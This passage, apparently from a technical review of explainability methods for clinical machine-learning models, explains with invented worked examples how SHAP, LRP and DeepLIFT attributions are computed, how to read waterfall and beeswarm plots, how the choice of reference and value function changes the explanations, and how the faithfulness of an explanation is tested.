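A chart of the two SHAP values also does not show the interaction. Consider a second model that predicts 30% for high lactate alone, 25% for low blood pressure alone and 45% for both. Its features do not interact, yet its chart has the same values, +20 and +15. If the physician discards the blood pressure reading because it came from a faulty cuff, the second model's prediction falls by 15 points to 30%, matching the chart, but the first model's falls by 25 points to 20%.

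Interactions can also be negative. Lundberg and Lee used a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has either fever or cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, fever adds 5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, which average to a SHAP value of 1. Cough also gets 1. These two small positive values don't show that the score would rise to 5 if either symptom went away.

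Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, propose SHAP interaction values to separate the interactions between features from each feature's own effect, which ordinary SHAP bars combine. The values form a grid with one row and one column per feature. For the first model above, the diagonal holds the main effects, 10 for lactate and 5 for blood pressure, and the 20 points of interaction are split evenly between the other two cells. Twenty features have 190 pairs, which is too many for a bedside chart. The grid also covers only pairs, so it still has to divide up any effect that needs three features at once.

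### Three properties and one solution

Lundberg and Lee translated Shapley's argument into a statement about additive explanations. They ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the attributions add up to the model's prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets an attribution of zero. This makes no difference for a patient whose record is complete.
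- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset of the other features, its attribution does not fall.

Their theorem, which builds on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young, states that only the Shapley values have all three.

Lundberg and colleagues show that the Saabas method, an earlier method for decision trees, violates consistency. It follows a patient down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output at its split. Their first tree gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, the tree splits on fever first, which raises the average to 40, so fever gets 20. It then splits on cough, which raises the average to 80, so cough gets 40.

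The second tree adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more than in the first tree. It splits on cough first, which raises the average from 25 to 50, and the split on fever then raises it to 90. Cough therefore gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough's attribution fell from 40 to 25 only because cough moved to the top of the tree. SHAP averages over both orders, so cough gets 30 in the first tree and 35 in the second, while fever gets 30 in both.

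Lundberg and Lee conclude that any additive method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy or consistency. The two-input network from the LRP example above shows how SHAP differs from LRP. With zeros as the reference, the network's score is 0 with neither input, 0 with x₁ alone, 4 with x₂ alone and 5 with both. SHAP therefore assigns 0.5 to x₁ and 4.5 to x₂, whereas LRP's basic rule assigns them 0 and 5.

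The theorem applies only once the value function is fixed. Suppose the physician compares the same patient with someone who already has high lactate but normal blood pressure. The base value is now 20%, lactate gets 0 and blood pressure gets 25. The model and the patient are the same, and both explanations have all three properties. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that the theorem determines one division for each value function but not which value function to use. It therefore cannot show that a particular SHAP chart is the only fair explanation of a prediction.

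Lundberg and colleagues showed the first fever-and-cough tree to 34 crowd workers. The patient's score was 80 and the average was 20, and the workers were asked to divide the 60-point difference between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches SHAP. This is only modest evidence that people find SHAP's division natural, because people can understand a tree with two symptoms at a glance, unlike the medical models they want SHAP to explain.

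### The number of subsets

The formula uses the value function for every subset of the features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, twenty have about a million, and fifty have about 10¹⁵. Calculating the value of each subset takes one prediction for every background patient. With 20 features and 100 background patients, explaining one prediction takes about 100 million runs of the model.

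Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, found the same limit with neural networks, where the standard software for trying every subset ran out of memory beyond about a million subsets, or 20 features. Their method calculates upper and lower bounds for many subsets at once and subdivides only where the bounds are still far apart. It found exact values for a network with 25 features in about five minutes. For a network with 60 features, it narrowed every value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds, but it failed to find tight bounds on three other datasets with fewer than 60 features.

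Shortcuts for computing exact SHAP values depend on the structure of the model. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists models that have such shortcuts, including decision trees, linear models and some types less common in medicine, such as Gaussian processes. For other models, researchers usually estimate the values.

### Sampling and Kernel SHAP

The simplest way to estimate SHAP values is to sample random orders of the features instead of trying them all. For each order, the software starts with the values of a background patient, replaces them one at a time with those of the patient in question, and records how the prediction changes at each step. A feature's estimated SHAP value is its average change over many orders. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. Because the orders are random, two runs will usually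 give slightly different charts.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, obtains all the values together from a regression. It samples subsets of features, calculates the value function for each, and looks for the numbers φ₁ to φₙ that best reproduce these results when the software adds up the φ of every feature in the subset. The fit gives a subset of s features the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

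where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one or nine has a weight of 0.1 and a subset of five has a weight of 1/700, which is 70 times smaller. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the full subset, so the software treats those two as strict requirements: the fit must start at the base value and end at the patient's prediction.

In the lactate example, the base value must be 10 and the attributions must add up to 35. The explanation must then fit two results with equal weights, 20% for lactate alone and 15% for blood pressure alone. The best fit is again 20 points for lactate and 15 for blood pressure. This implies 30% for lactate alone and 25% for blood pressure alone, both 10 points too high. No additive explanation that meets both requirements can fit better, because the attributions must also include the effect of the interaction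 between lactate and blood pressure.

A regression on all the subsets gives the exact Shapley values, and a regression on a sample of them gives an approximation. Chen and colleagues compared several estimators on models for which they could calculate the true values. With 10 and 79 features, a version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each sampled subset with its opposite approached the true values fastest. With 280 features, methods that use more of their samples on the features whose contributions vary most did better.

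### Shortcuts for linear models, trees and networks

A linear model has no interactions, so a feature adds the same amount in every order. Linear SHAP needs only the feature's weight and its average in the background group:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Suppose a logistic regression has a weight of 0.4 for each mmol/L of lactate. If the patient's lactate is 5.0 and the average is 1.5, the SHAP value is 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4. With a weight of −0.04 for each mmHg of systolic blood pressure, a patient at 90 when the average is 110 gets −0.04 × −20 = 0.8. Lundberg and Lee give the model's intercept as the base value, but the base value and the SHAP values add up to the model's prediction only if the base value is the average prediction. Other additive models allow similar shortcuts. For a naive Bayes classifier with two classes, *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that the Shapley values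 are the model's log-odds contributions shifted by a fixed amount, if the background group is chosen suitably.

Tree SHAP computes SHAP values for decision trees and for models that add up many trees, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. For 100 features there are about 10³⁰ subsets, but a tree treats most of them alike because a patient's path passes only a few splits. Tree SHAP sends all the subsets down the tree together and tracks what fraction of the subsets of each size reaches each leaf. By additivity, the values for the whole model are the sum of the values for its trees. Lundberg and colleagues report that the calculation takes 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features.

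Tree SHAP has two versions. One fills in unknown features from a background group, and Chen and colleagues class it as exact for that value function. The other, the path-dependent version, needs no background group. When it reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. In the first fever-and-cough tree, with only the cough known, it would average 0 and 80 to get 40. Chen and colleagues describe this as a biased estimate of the average over patients who share the known values. According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), the software uses the path-dependent version unless the user supplies background data, so readers can't tell from the term "Tree SHAP" in a paper's methods section which version's values the paper reports.

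Deep SHAP works backwards through a neural network, much like LRP. It runs the network once for the patient and once for a reference, and at each neuron it divides the change in output by the change in input. It multiplies these ratios on the way back, and it can average the results over several references. Deep SHAP is not always exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single reference, although Sarpong and Commey describe it that way. In the two-input network above, with zeros as the reference, both hidden neurons have a ratio of 1, and Deep SHAP assigns 0 to x₁ and 5 to x₂, whereas the exact values are 0.5 and 4.5. It compares only the reference with the full input, so it leaves out the case in which x₂ acts alone and the second hidden neuron stays switched off. Chen and colleagues class Deep SHAP as biased, which fits this result.

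| Method | Models | Result | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every subset | Any, up to about 20 features | Exact | None beyond the value function |
| Random orders | Any | Estimate that varies between runs | Enough orders |
| Kernel SHAP | Any | Estimate that varies between runs, exact with every subset | Enough subsets |
| Linear SHAP | Linear | Exact | Unknown features unrelated to known ones |
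| Tree SHAP, background group | Trees | Exact | Unknown features unrelated to known ones |
| Tree SHAP, path-dependent | Trees | Approximation, same every time | Training cases at each split stand in for similar patients |
| Deep SHAP | Neural networks | Approximation, same every time for fixed references | Neurons respond in proportion between reference and patient |

The sampling methods and Deep SHAP also normally treat unknown features as unrelated to the known ones. "Exact" in the table means only that the numbers match Shapley's formula for the chosen value function.

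### Bars in log-odds

SHAP software commonly explains a classifier's raw score, so many SHAP charts are not in percentage points. For logistic regression and most gradient-boosted classifiers, this score is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.2, while a risk of 50% means even odds and log-odds of 0.

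In the logistic regression above, lactate contributed 1.4 and blood pressure 0.8. Added to the base value of −2.2, they give a total of 0, which is a predicted risk of 50%. The bars show changes in log-odds, not percentage points, so the same 0.8 takes a patient from 10% to 20%, from 50% to 69%, or from 95% to just under 98%. Odds are easier to think in, since adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles them. Here lactate multiplies the odds by about 4.1 and blood pressure by about 2.2, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 1.

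Changing the scale can also create an interaction. In log-odds, lactate adds 1.4 whether it comes first or second. In probability, it adds 21 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, because the second step starts from a higher risk. With a single patient at −2.2 as the baseline, the SHAP values in probability are about 25.6 points for lactate and 14.4 for blood pressure.

When a SHAP chart is in log-odds, converting its base value to a probability does not necessarily give the average risk of the background group. Suppose the group consists of two patients with log-odds of −4.2 and −0.2. The chart starts at their average, −2.2, which converts to 10%. But the patients' risks are 1.5% and 45%, which average 23%.

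Researchers disagree about whether to use log-odds or probability. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends log-odds because probabilities do not naturally add up, which it regards as a basic limitation of additive explanations for classifiers. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) favours probability because equal changes in log-odds can mean very different changes in risk. The choice can also change which features appear most important, as in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), where the same model's features rank differently on the two scales. One reason is that a feature may mainly separate low-risk patients from one another. For these patients, a large increase in log-odds, from −6 to −4, raises the risk only from 0.2% to 1.8%.

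### Reading a waterfall plot

A waterfall plot explains one patient's prediction. In the SHAP software, the base value is at the bottom, labeled E[f(X)], and the prediction is at the top, labeled f(x). Each row in between is one feature, with the patient's value next to its name. Red bars move the total to the right and blue bars move it to the left. The largest bar is at the top, and the lowest row usually combines the features without their own row.

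A reader should check the chart's unit first. If the end values are −2.2 and 0, the chart is probably in log-odds, and the values convert to probabilities of 10% and 50%. The bars show how the features account for the difference between them. The row that combines several features also needs checking, because its bar may be near zero when one feature contributes +0.6 and another −0.6.

The points where one bar of a waterfall plot ends and the next begins are usually not model predictions, although they look like them. In the first lactate example, a plot that starts with lactate moves from 10% to 30% and then to 45%. The model predicts 20% when only lactate is known, and it never predicts 30% for this patient. Lundberg and Lee's original diagram shows these steps for a single order of features, and they note that SHAP values are averages over all orders.

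A medically abnormal value can still have a very short bar. In a linear model, a short bar can mean that the patient's value is close to the background group's average, and in intensive care that average may itself be abnormal. The plot also has no error bars, so it looks the same whether the model was trained on thousands of similar patients or none.

### Reading a beeswarm plot

A beeswarm plot, or summary plot, shows the SHAP values of a whole population. Each row is a feature, and each patient has one dot in every row. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, so a dot on the right means the feature raised that patient's prediction, and a dot on the left means it lowered it. The dot's colour shows the feature's value, usually from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up and thicken the row where many patients have similar SHAP values. A red bar in a waterfall plot marks a feature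 that raised the prediction, but a red dot in a beeswarm plot marks a high feature value, which lowered the prediction if the dot is on the left.

Lundberg and colleagues made such a plot for a model that predicts the risk of death over up to 20 years, trained on 9,932 people from an American health survey. Age is in the top row, and its colours change smoothly from blue on the left to red on the right, so the predicted risk rises steadily with age. Most of the dots for systolic blood pressure are near zero, with a long red tail to the right, because only a minority of people have blood pressure high enough to raise their predicted risk much. Several other measurements also have long tails only on the right, so extreme values could raise the predicted risk a lot, but no value could lower it by nearly as much.

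The rows are ordered by the sum of each feature's absolute SHAP values, which can put very different features side by side. Suppose a rare but dangerous finding has a SHAP value of 2 for 5 patients in 100 and roughly 0 for the rest, while a routine measurement has a value of 0.1 or −0.1 for everyone. Both sums are about 10, so the two features rank about equally. The finding hardly matters for most patients, but it may decide the prediction for the other five.

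The dots are not labelled by patient, so a reader cannot follow one patient from row to row or see which features acted together. A wide spread among dots of the same colour suggests that the feature interacts with another, but does not show which one. To show interactions, Lundberg and colleagues use a dependence plot, which has a feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. When they coloured the dots for blood pressure by age, the plot showed that the same high pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones.

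A beeswarm plot also reflects only the model's predictions, not patient outcomes, so a model that ranks patients badly can produce as orderly a plot as one that ranks them well.

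## What each method compares the patient with

Every attribution divides up the difference between the explained case and a reference, which can be another input, a group of patients or a level of the output. LRP, as Bach and colleagues first stated it, measures the score from zero, the point of greatest uncertainty, while SHAP measures it from the base value.

The sepsis patient in the opening example had a predicted risk of 34% against an average of 12%, so SHAP divides a difference of 22 percentage points. For the same patient, LRP divides −16 points, because Bach and colleagues subtract 0.5 from a probability. The SHAP total is positive because the patient's risk is above the group's average, while the LRP total is negative because the predicted probability of death is below 50%. The SHAP chart could therefore be mostly red and the LRP chart mostly blue without either being wrong.

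### Where zero is not neutral

A raw score of zero doesn't always mean that a network is undecided. A network with several classes computes one raw score per class and converts them to probabilities together, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Suppose a network with two classes gives a slide a score of 5 for "tumour" and 7 for "normal". The probability of tumour is only 12%, yet LRP applied to the tumour score has +5 to distribute and may produce a map full of red. A developer can avoid this by applying LRP to the tumour score minus the normal score, which is −2.

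Under all five rules worked through earlier, a pixel with the value 0 gets no relevance, because it contributes 0 × w to every neuron it feeds. If 0 stands for black, the explanation can never highlight black areas. This is a problem on a chest X-ray, where a dark area of air beside a lung may show that it has collapsed. Many developers rescale their images so that average brightness becomes 0, in which case mid-grey pixels get no relevance.

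Sarpong and Commey think zero is almost always the wrong reference for images and prefer a blurred or average image. They cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues on Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input. For the same model and image, switching from a zero reference to an average one could reverse the sign of most attributions.

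### Choosing the background group

SHAP users can choose the reference, and their choice can change a chart a great deal. The logistic regression from the previous section has weights of 0.4 for lactate and −0.04 for systolic blood pressure. The table shows how SHAP explains the model's log-odds score of 0, a 50% risk, when the same patient (lactate 5.0, pressure 90) is compared with three invented groups.

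| Background group | Average lactate | Average pressure | Base value | Lactate | Blood pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy people | 1.0 | 120 | −2.8 (6%) | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| All hospital patients | 1.5 | 110 | −2.2 (10%) | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| A ward for patients in shock | 4.0 | 85 | −0.2 (45%) | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The last three columns of each row add up to 0, the patient's score. When the patient is compared with the rest of the ward, a systolic pressure of 90 gets a blue bar because the other patients have even lower pressures. The arithmetic is right, but a clinician who took that bar to mean that the patient's blood pressure is reassuring would be badly wrong.

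Which of the three groups to use depends on the question. Healthy people are a sensible comparison if the question is why the software flagged this patient at all. Comparing with patients on the ward makes more sense if a doctor wants to know why this patient ranks above the one in the next bed, because it removes whatever the patients there have in common.

In a linear model, changing the comparison group shifts a feature's SHAP value by the same amount for every patient. For example, switching from all hospital patients to the ward's patients lowers everyone's lactate bar by 1.0. The difference between two patients' lactate bars therefore stays the same, but the order of the bars within one patient's chart may change. If the model includes interactions between features, the differences between patients can change too.

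Comparing a patient with a background group also gives common findings smaller SHAP values than rare ones. If a model counts symptoms, and 70% of the background group have fever and 10% have a rash, a patient with both gets 0.3 for fever and 0.9 for the rash, although the model adds one point for each. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an abstract version of this case and regard it as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree. They argue that the value further from its average contributes more to the distance from the average prediction, which SHAP is meant to explain.

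Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument, as long as the reader knows that the chart shows what is unusual about the patient. A reader who wants to know how the model treats the two symptoms would do better with the version of SHAP that Sundararajan and Najmi favour, which compares the case with one chosen input. If that input is a patient with neither symptom, fever and rash each get a score of 1.

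An "average patient" is a poor choice when a method compares the patient with a single input. Averaging yes-or-no features can give values that no real patient has, such as 0.45 for "female" and 0.7 for "fever". The model's prediction for these averaged values also generally equals its average prediction only if the model is linear.

### Two meanings of "absent"

After choosing a comparison group, the user still has to decide how SHAP should handle correlated features, by choosing between two versions of its value function. The interventional version keeps the patient's known values and copies the others from background patients, whether or not the combination makes sense. The conditional version averages the model's output only over patients who share the known values.

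Janzing and colleagues show the difference with two binary features that always have the same value. In a medical version of their example, one feature is a diagnosis of diabetes and the other is a prescription for a diabetes drug. Half of the patients have both and half have neither. The model outputs 1 if the diagnosis is present and 0 otherwise, and does not use the prescription. The explanation is for a patient who has both.

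| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diagnosis | 1 | 1 |
| Prescription | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of the diagnosis** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **SHAP value of the prescription** | **0** | **0.25** |

The interventional and conditional versions differ only in the row where just the prescription is known. The interventional version copies the diagnosis from a random patient, so the average output stays at 0.5. The conditional version looks only at patients with a prescription, all of whom have the diagnosis, so the average is 1. Whichever feature comes first then adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.25.

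This does not breach the null-player axiom, even though the model never reads the prescription. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom concerns what a feature adds to the game, not whether the model reads it. In the conditional game, the prescription does add something, because knowing it raises the average from 0.5 to 1.

Janzing and colleagues argue that Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition is wrong and their interventional approximation is right, so work on better conditional estimates takes SHAP in the wrong direction. They distinguish the patient's real features from the numbers entered into the model. To find out how one input affects the output, one changes that number and lets the other inputs vary as they usually do. This intervention is on the software, so it requires no assumption about how diabetes and its treatment are related in the body.

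Tree SHAP's path-dependent version takes a third approach. It implicitly assumes a distribution of features "generated by the tree", as Lundberg described it in an email to Sundararajan and Najmi. It partly accounts for correlation between features, but a feature that appears in no tree always gets a SHAP value of zero.

### Credit for unused features

The main objection to conditional SHAP is that it gives credit to features the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data on 442 people with diabetes, to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional SHAP gave nonzero values to the other seven, while SHAP with a single reference gave them zero. The researchers point out that in a fairness audit, a feature the developer had deliberately kept out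 of the model's decisions could still appear to influence them.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same with 25,535 people from an American health survey. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index, which was not an input, to the list of features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it credit and reduced the values of the others. So the values given to the model's inputs depended on which other features the researchers listed.

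They also see a use for this, because conditional SHAP can reveal when a model depends on a protected characteristic indirectly, through features correlated with it. They concede that a plain correlation analysis can find such proxies too.

Chen and colleagues ranked each loan applicant's features by SHAP value and set them to the average one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. However, the model was a logistic regression, for which an interventional SHAP value in log-odds is exactly the change from setting the feature to its average. The test therefore favors the interventional ranking by definition.

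### Patients who cannot exist

Interventional SHAP has a different weakness. It runs the model on combinations of features that no patient has, such as a diagnosis without a prescription in the diabetes example. This did not distort the explanation there because the model did not use prescriptions, but it can do so when a model uses both features.

Suppose a second model predicts a 60% risk for patients with both the diagnosis and the prescription, and 20% for patients with neither. Its training data contained nobody with just one of the two, so training did not determine its output for such patients. Suppose it gives 100% for a diagnosis without a prescription and 20% for a prescription without a diagnosis. For a patient with both, the interventional values are +30 points for the diagnosis and −10 for the prescription. The negative value comes entirely from the model's output for a kind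 of patient absent from its training data, although it looks like a benefit of treatment. Conditional SHAP gives each feature +10 points.

The −10 is still true of the model, which would start predicting 100% if the hospital's prescription data went missing. The model's developer would want to know that beforehand, but it doesn't matter to a clinician reading an ordinary patient's chart.

Conditional SHAP avoids these impossible patients, but it gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on every real patient. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses a similar example, a model that adds two identical features, and concludes that conditional explanations could mislead. That model is a weak example, because conditional and interventional SHAP both give each feature 0.5 for a patient with both features at 1. Halving the model's output makes a better example, because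 the halved model matches the diagnosis-only model for every patient who can exist. For the same patient, conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25 in both models. Interventional SHAP also gives each feature 0.25 in the model that uses both, but in the diagnosis-only model it gives the diagnosis 0.5 and the other feature 0.

Ignoring that distinction is an advantage for some research. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of the genes plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP, because conditional SHAP gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped, though both did better than chance.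 They also showed that a different model, an elastic net, spreads its weights over correlated genes by itself, so a researcher can get much of the benefit by changing the model and keeping interventional SHAP.

### Estimating the conditional version

The conditional version is also hard to compute from real data. It needs the average prediction for patients who share the known values, and there may be no other patient with a lactate of 3.72. Sundararajan and Najmi work out the extreme case, in which each of the patient's values is unique in the dataset. Any single value then identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same amount. If the sepsis patient had ten features, each would get 2.2 of the 22 points, including features the model doesn't use.

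The usual remedy is to count patients with similar values as matching. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, got different attributions, and found no clear way to choose a tolerance.

Another option, used by Chen and colleagues, is to assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. A formula then gives the conditional averages of a linear model. In one of their simulations, the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and all three inputs are 1. The SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3 if the features are independent, and 1, 2.4 and 2.6 if x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8. As that correlation approaches 1, the SHAP values of x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5. Laboratory values are often far from normally distributed, so on clinical data the assumption adds an error that the chart does not show.

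Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on whether an explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. Explaining one patient's prediction means explaining the model, so the interventional version is the better default in clinical software, while the conditional version suits a search for disease markers. Sarpong and Commey likewise recommend using interventional Tree SHAP for tabular data and discussing the conditional version when features are structurally connected.

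Treating strongly correlated features as one feature can also help. If "diabetes diagnosis or prescription" is one feature, both versions give it 0.5 for the first model and +20 points for the second. The chart loses some detail, but most of that detail depended on which version was used.

### How LRP, DeepLIFT and SHAP are related

LRP runs the network only on the actual case, so it needs no invented patient for comparison. It is related to SHAP through DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues that compares the case with a reference. Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT and makes the comparison in the same way.

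Lundberg and Lee class all three as additive methods, which is a weak condition, since nearly any list of numbers that adds up to the score would qualify. They also claim, crediting Shrikumar and colleagues, that LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference activations of all neurons fixed at zero.

That claim holds for LRP's basic rule, and for the epsilon rule when ε is negligible, but not for the positive-only, gamma or alpha-beta rules, which treat positive and negative contributions differently. Sarpong and Commey add that the related match between the epsilon rule and gradient times input no longer holds when different layers use different rules.

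Biases are the other complication, because they can make a neuron active even when every input is zero, or keep it off until its input is large enough. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1) outputs 1 when x = 2. LRP's basic rule gives x a relevance of 2 and the bias a relevance of −1. DeepLIFT with a reference input of 0 compares the output of 1 with a reference output of 0 and gives x the whole difference, 1. The two methods agree only if DeepLIFT also treats the bias as an input with a reference value of zero, which people don't normally do.

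The basic rule satisfies local accuracy when no relevance is lost, so by Lundberg and Lee's theorem it can't also satisfy consistency. In the two-input network from the LRP section, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and zeros as the reference, x₁ adds 0 to the output if it is introduced before x₂ and 1 if it is introduced after.

Now take another network, whose score is the smaller of the two inputs:

f = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1 − 0 = 1

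Here too, x₁ adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so consistency requires the same attribution for x₁ in both networks. SHAP gives it 0.5 in both, but the basic rule gives it 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. The basic rule uses only the network's state with both inputs present. In that state, a small increase in x₁ leaves the score unchanged in the first network but raises it in the second.

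SHAP and DeepLIFT can also explain the first network against a different reference. Suppose the two inputs are the darkness of two patches on a slide, and that in normal tissue they would be 0 and 1. The network's score is 2 for that reference, 2.5 if only x₁ takes its actual value, 4 if only x₂ does, and 5 if both do. Changing x₁ to its actual value adds 0.5 if x₁ changes first and 1 if it changes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.75. Changing x₂ adds 2 if it changes first and 2.5 if it changes second, so its SHAP value is 2.25.

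| Method | Reference | Amount to divide | x₁ | x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP, basic rule | Zero score | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT | (0, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| SHAP | (0, 0) | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| DeepLIFT | (0, 1) | 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| SHAP | (0, 1) | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

The SHAP value of x₁ rose from 0.5 to 0.75 because the reference for x₂ changed, even though the reference for x₁ stayed at 0. If the background group contained both references, the SHAP values would be the averages, 0.625 for x₁ and 3.375 for x₂.

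### How much methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues measured such differences and named them the disagreement problem. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, the study compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For example, it is exactly 0.5 if one method ranks five features in the order lactate, age, creatinine, platelets, blood pressure, and another ranks them creatinine, age, lactate, blood pressure, platelets. A clinician who saw the first ranking would name lactate as the main reason for the prediction, while a clinician who saw the second would name creatinine.

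How worrying a disagreement between methods is depends on what they were meant to compute. Sarpong and Commey argue that we can learn about the model from a disagreement only if the methods share a reference, a definition of absence and other choices of this kind. A gradient and a SHAP value are different quantities, so it would be odd if they always matched. Before reporting a disagreement, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same output and the same features, then comparing their references and value functions, and then measuring how much of the gap is sampling error.

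In the table above, these checks explain most of the gap between LRP's 0 and 5 and SHAP's 0.75 and 2.25, because most of it comes from the reference. When both methods use zero as the reference, a gap of 0.5 remains. This remaining gap is not an error in either method. It arises because LRP does not account for what each input does without the other. Sarpong and Commey's argument is sound, but it mainly helps people who know how each chart was made. Two charts titled "feature importance" will still look like rival answers to the same question, and user studies are needed to find out how clinicians respond to that.

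They also cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements at once, and infer that disagreement is unavoidable. This goes a little too far, since everyone could in principle settle on the same compromise. But the theorem does suggest that better algorithms alone won't produce a single correct attribution.

### A checklist for reporting attributions

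Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. No professional body has adopted it as a standard. The medical examples below are invented.

| What to report | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Model and the output explained | Gradient-boosted trees, log-odds of death in hospital |
| Features, grouping and display | 20 laboratory values, with diagnosis and prescription combined |
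| Reference | 1,000 random admissions from the training hospital |
| Meaning of an absent feature | Interventional |
| Path or sampling of subsets | Exact calculation with Tree SHAP |
| Axioms that hold and fail | All of Shapley's axioms, for this value function |
| Approximation error and random seeds | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Sanity checks | Attributions change when the model's weights are randomised |
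| A measure of faithfulness or stability | Change in the prediction when top features are removed |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Lactate and blood pressure are correlated |

Most of this fits in a paragraph of a methods section. The reference and the meaning of an absent feature matter most for a SHAP chart, because a reader can't work out either from the chart.

The checklist is less useful for LRP. Sarpong and Commey count the conservation rule among the five choices that define an attribution, but none of the ten items names it. Researchers could complete the checklist without reporting which propagation rule they used in which layer.

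## Whether an attribution reports what the model used

A study can report all ten items on that checklist and still publish a misleading heatmap, because the list mostly covers how the attribution was computed. Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution shows what the model used, while plausibility is how right it looks to a human expert. A radiologist can judge plausibility by looking at the heatmap, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the network.

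Suppose a network gives a breast scan a 92% probability of cancer, and the heatmap is bright red over the tumour. A researcher replaces the tumour with normal-looking tissue, and the probability falls only to 90%. She then changes a strip of background that differs between the two scanners in the training data, and it falls to 30%. The heatmap is plausible because it marks the tumour, but unfaithful because the model relied far more on the background. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) lists several reasons a heatmap can cover a lesion the model did not rely on, including the structure of the image and how developers prepared it. For instance, a tumour with sharp edges will stand out in almost any map that picks up edges.

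A faithful heatmap can also seem absurd to a pathologist, as the heatmap of the ink mark described at the start would. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* therefore distinguishes whether changing a region changes the prediction from whether the explanation fits what pathologists know. It holds that clinical trust requires both.

### Removing the highest-ranked features

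The most common test of faithfulness is to remove features in the order of their attributions and measure how the model's score changes. For an image, the researcher ranks small patches by attribution, blanks out the top 5%, runs the model again and records the score, repeating this until no patches are left. If the ranking is good, the score falls early, so the area under the curve of score against patches removed is small. The researcher compares that area with the area obtained by removing patches in random order. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the top patches first.

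The two-input network from the LRP section had a score of 5. Setting x₂ to zero first lowers the score to 0, while setting x₁ to zero first lowers it only to 4. An attribution therefore does better on the test if it ranks x₂ first. All five LRP rules and SHAP ranked x₂ first. They gave x₁ very different shares, but the test uses only the order of the features, so they all get the same mark.

A more serious weakness is that removal produces images unlike anything in the training data, much as SHAP can produce impossible patients. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) describe a network that classified a satellite photograph as agricultural land with 90% certainty. When they covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, the certainty rose to 99%. In a removal test, that rise would count as evidence that the farmland didn't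 matter. A blanked-out patch in a pathology image is also unlike any tissue the network has processed.

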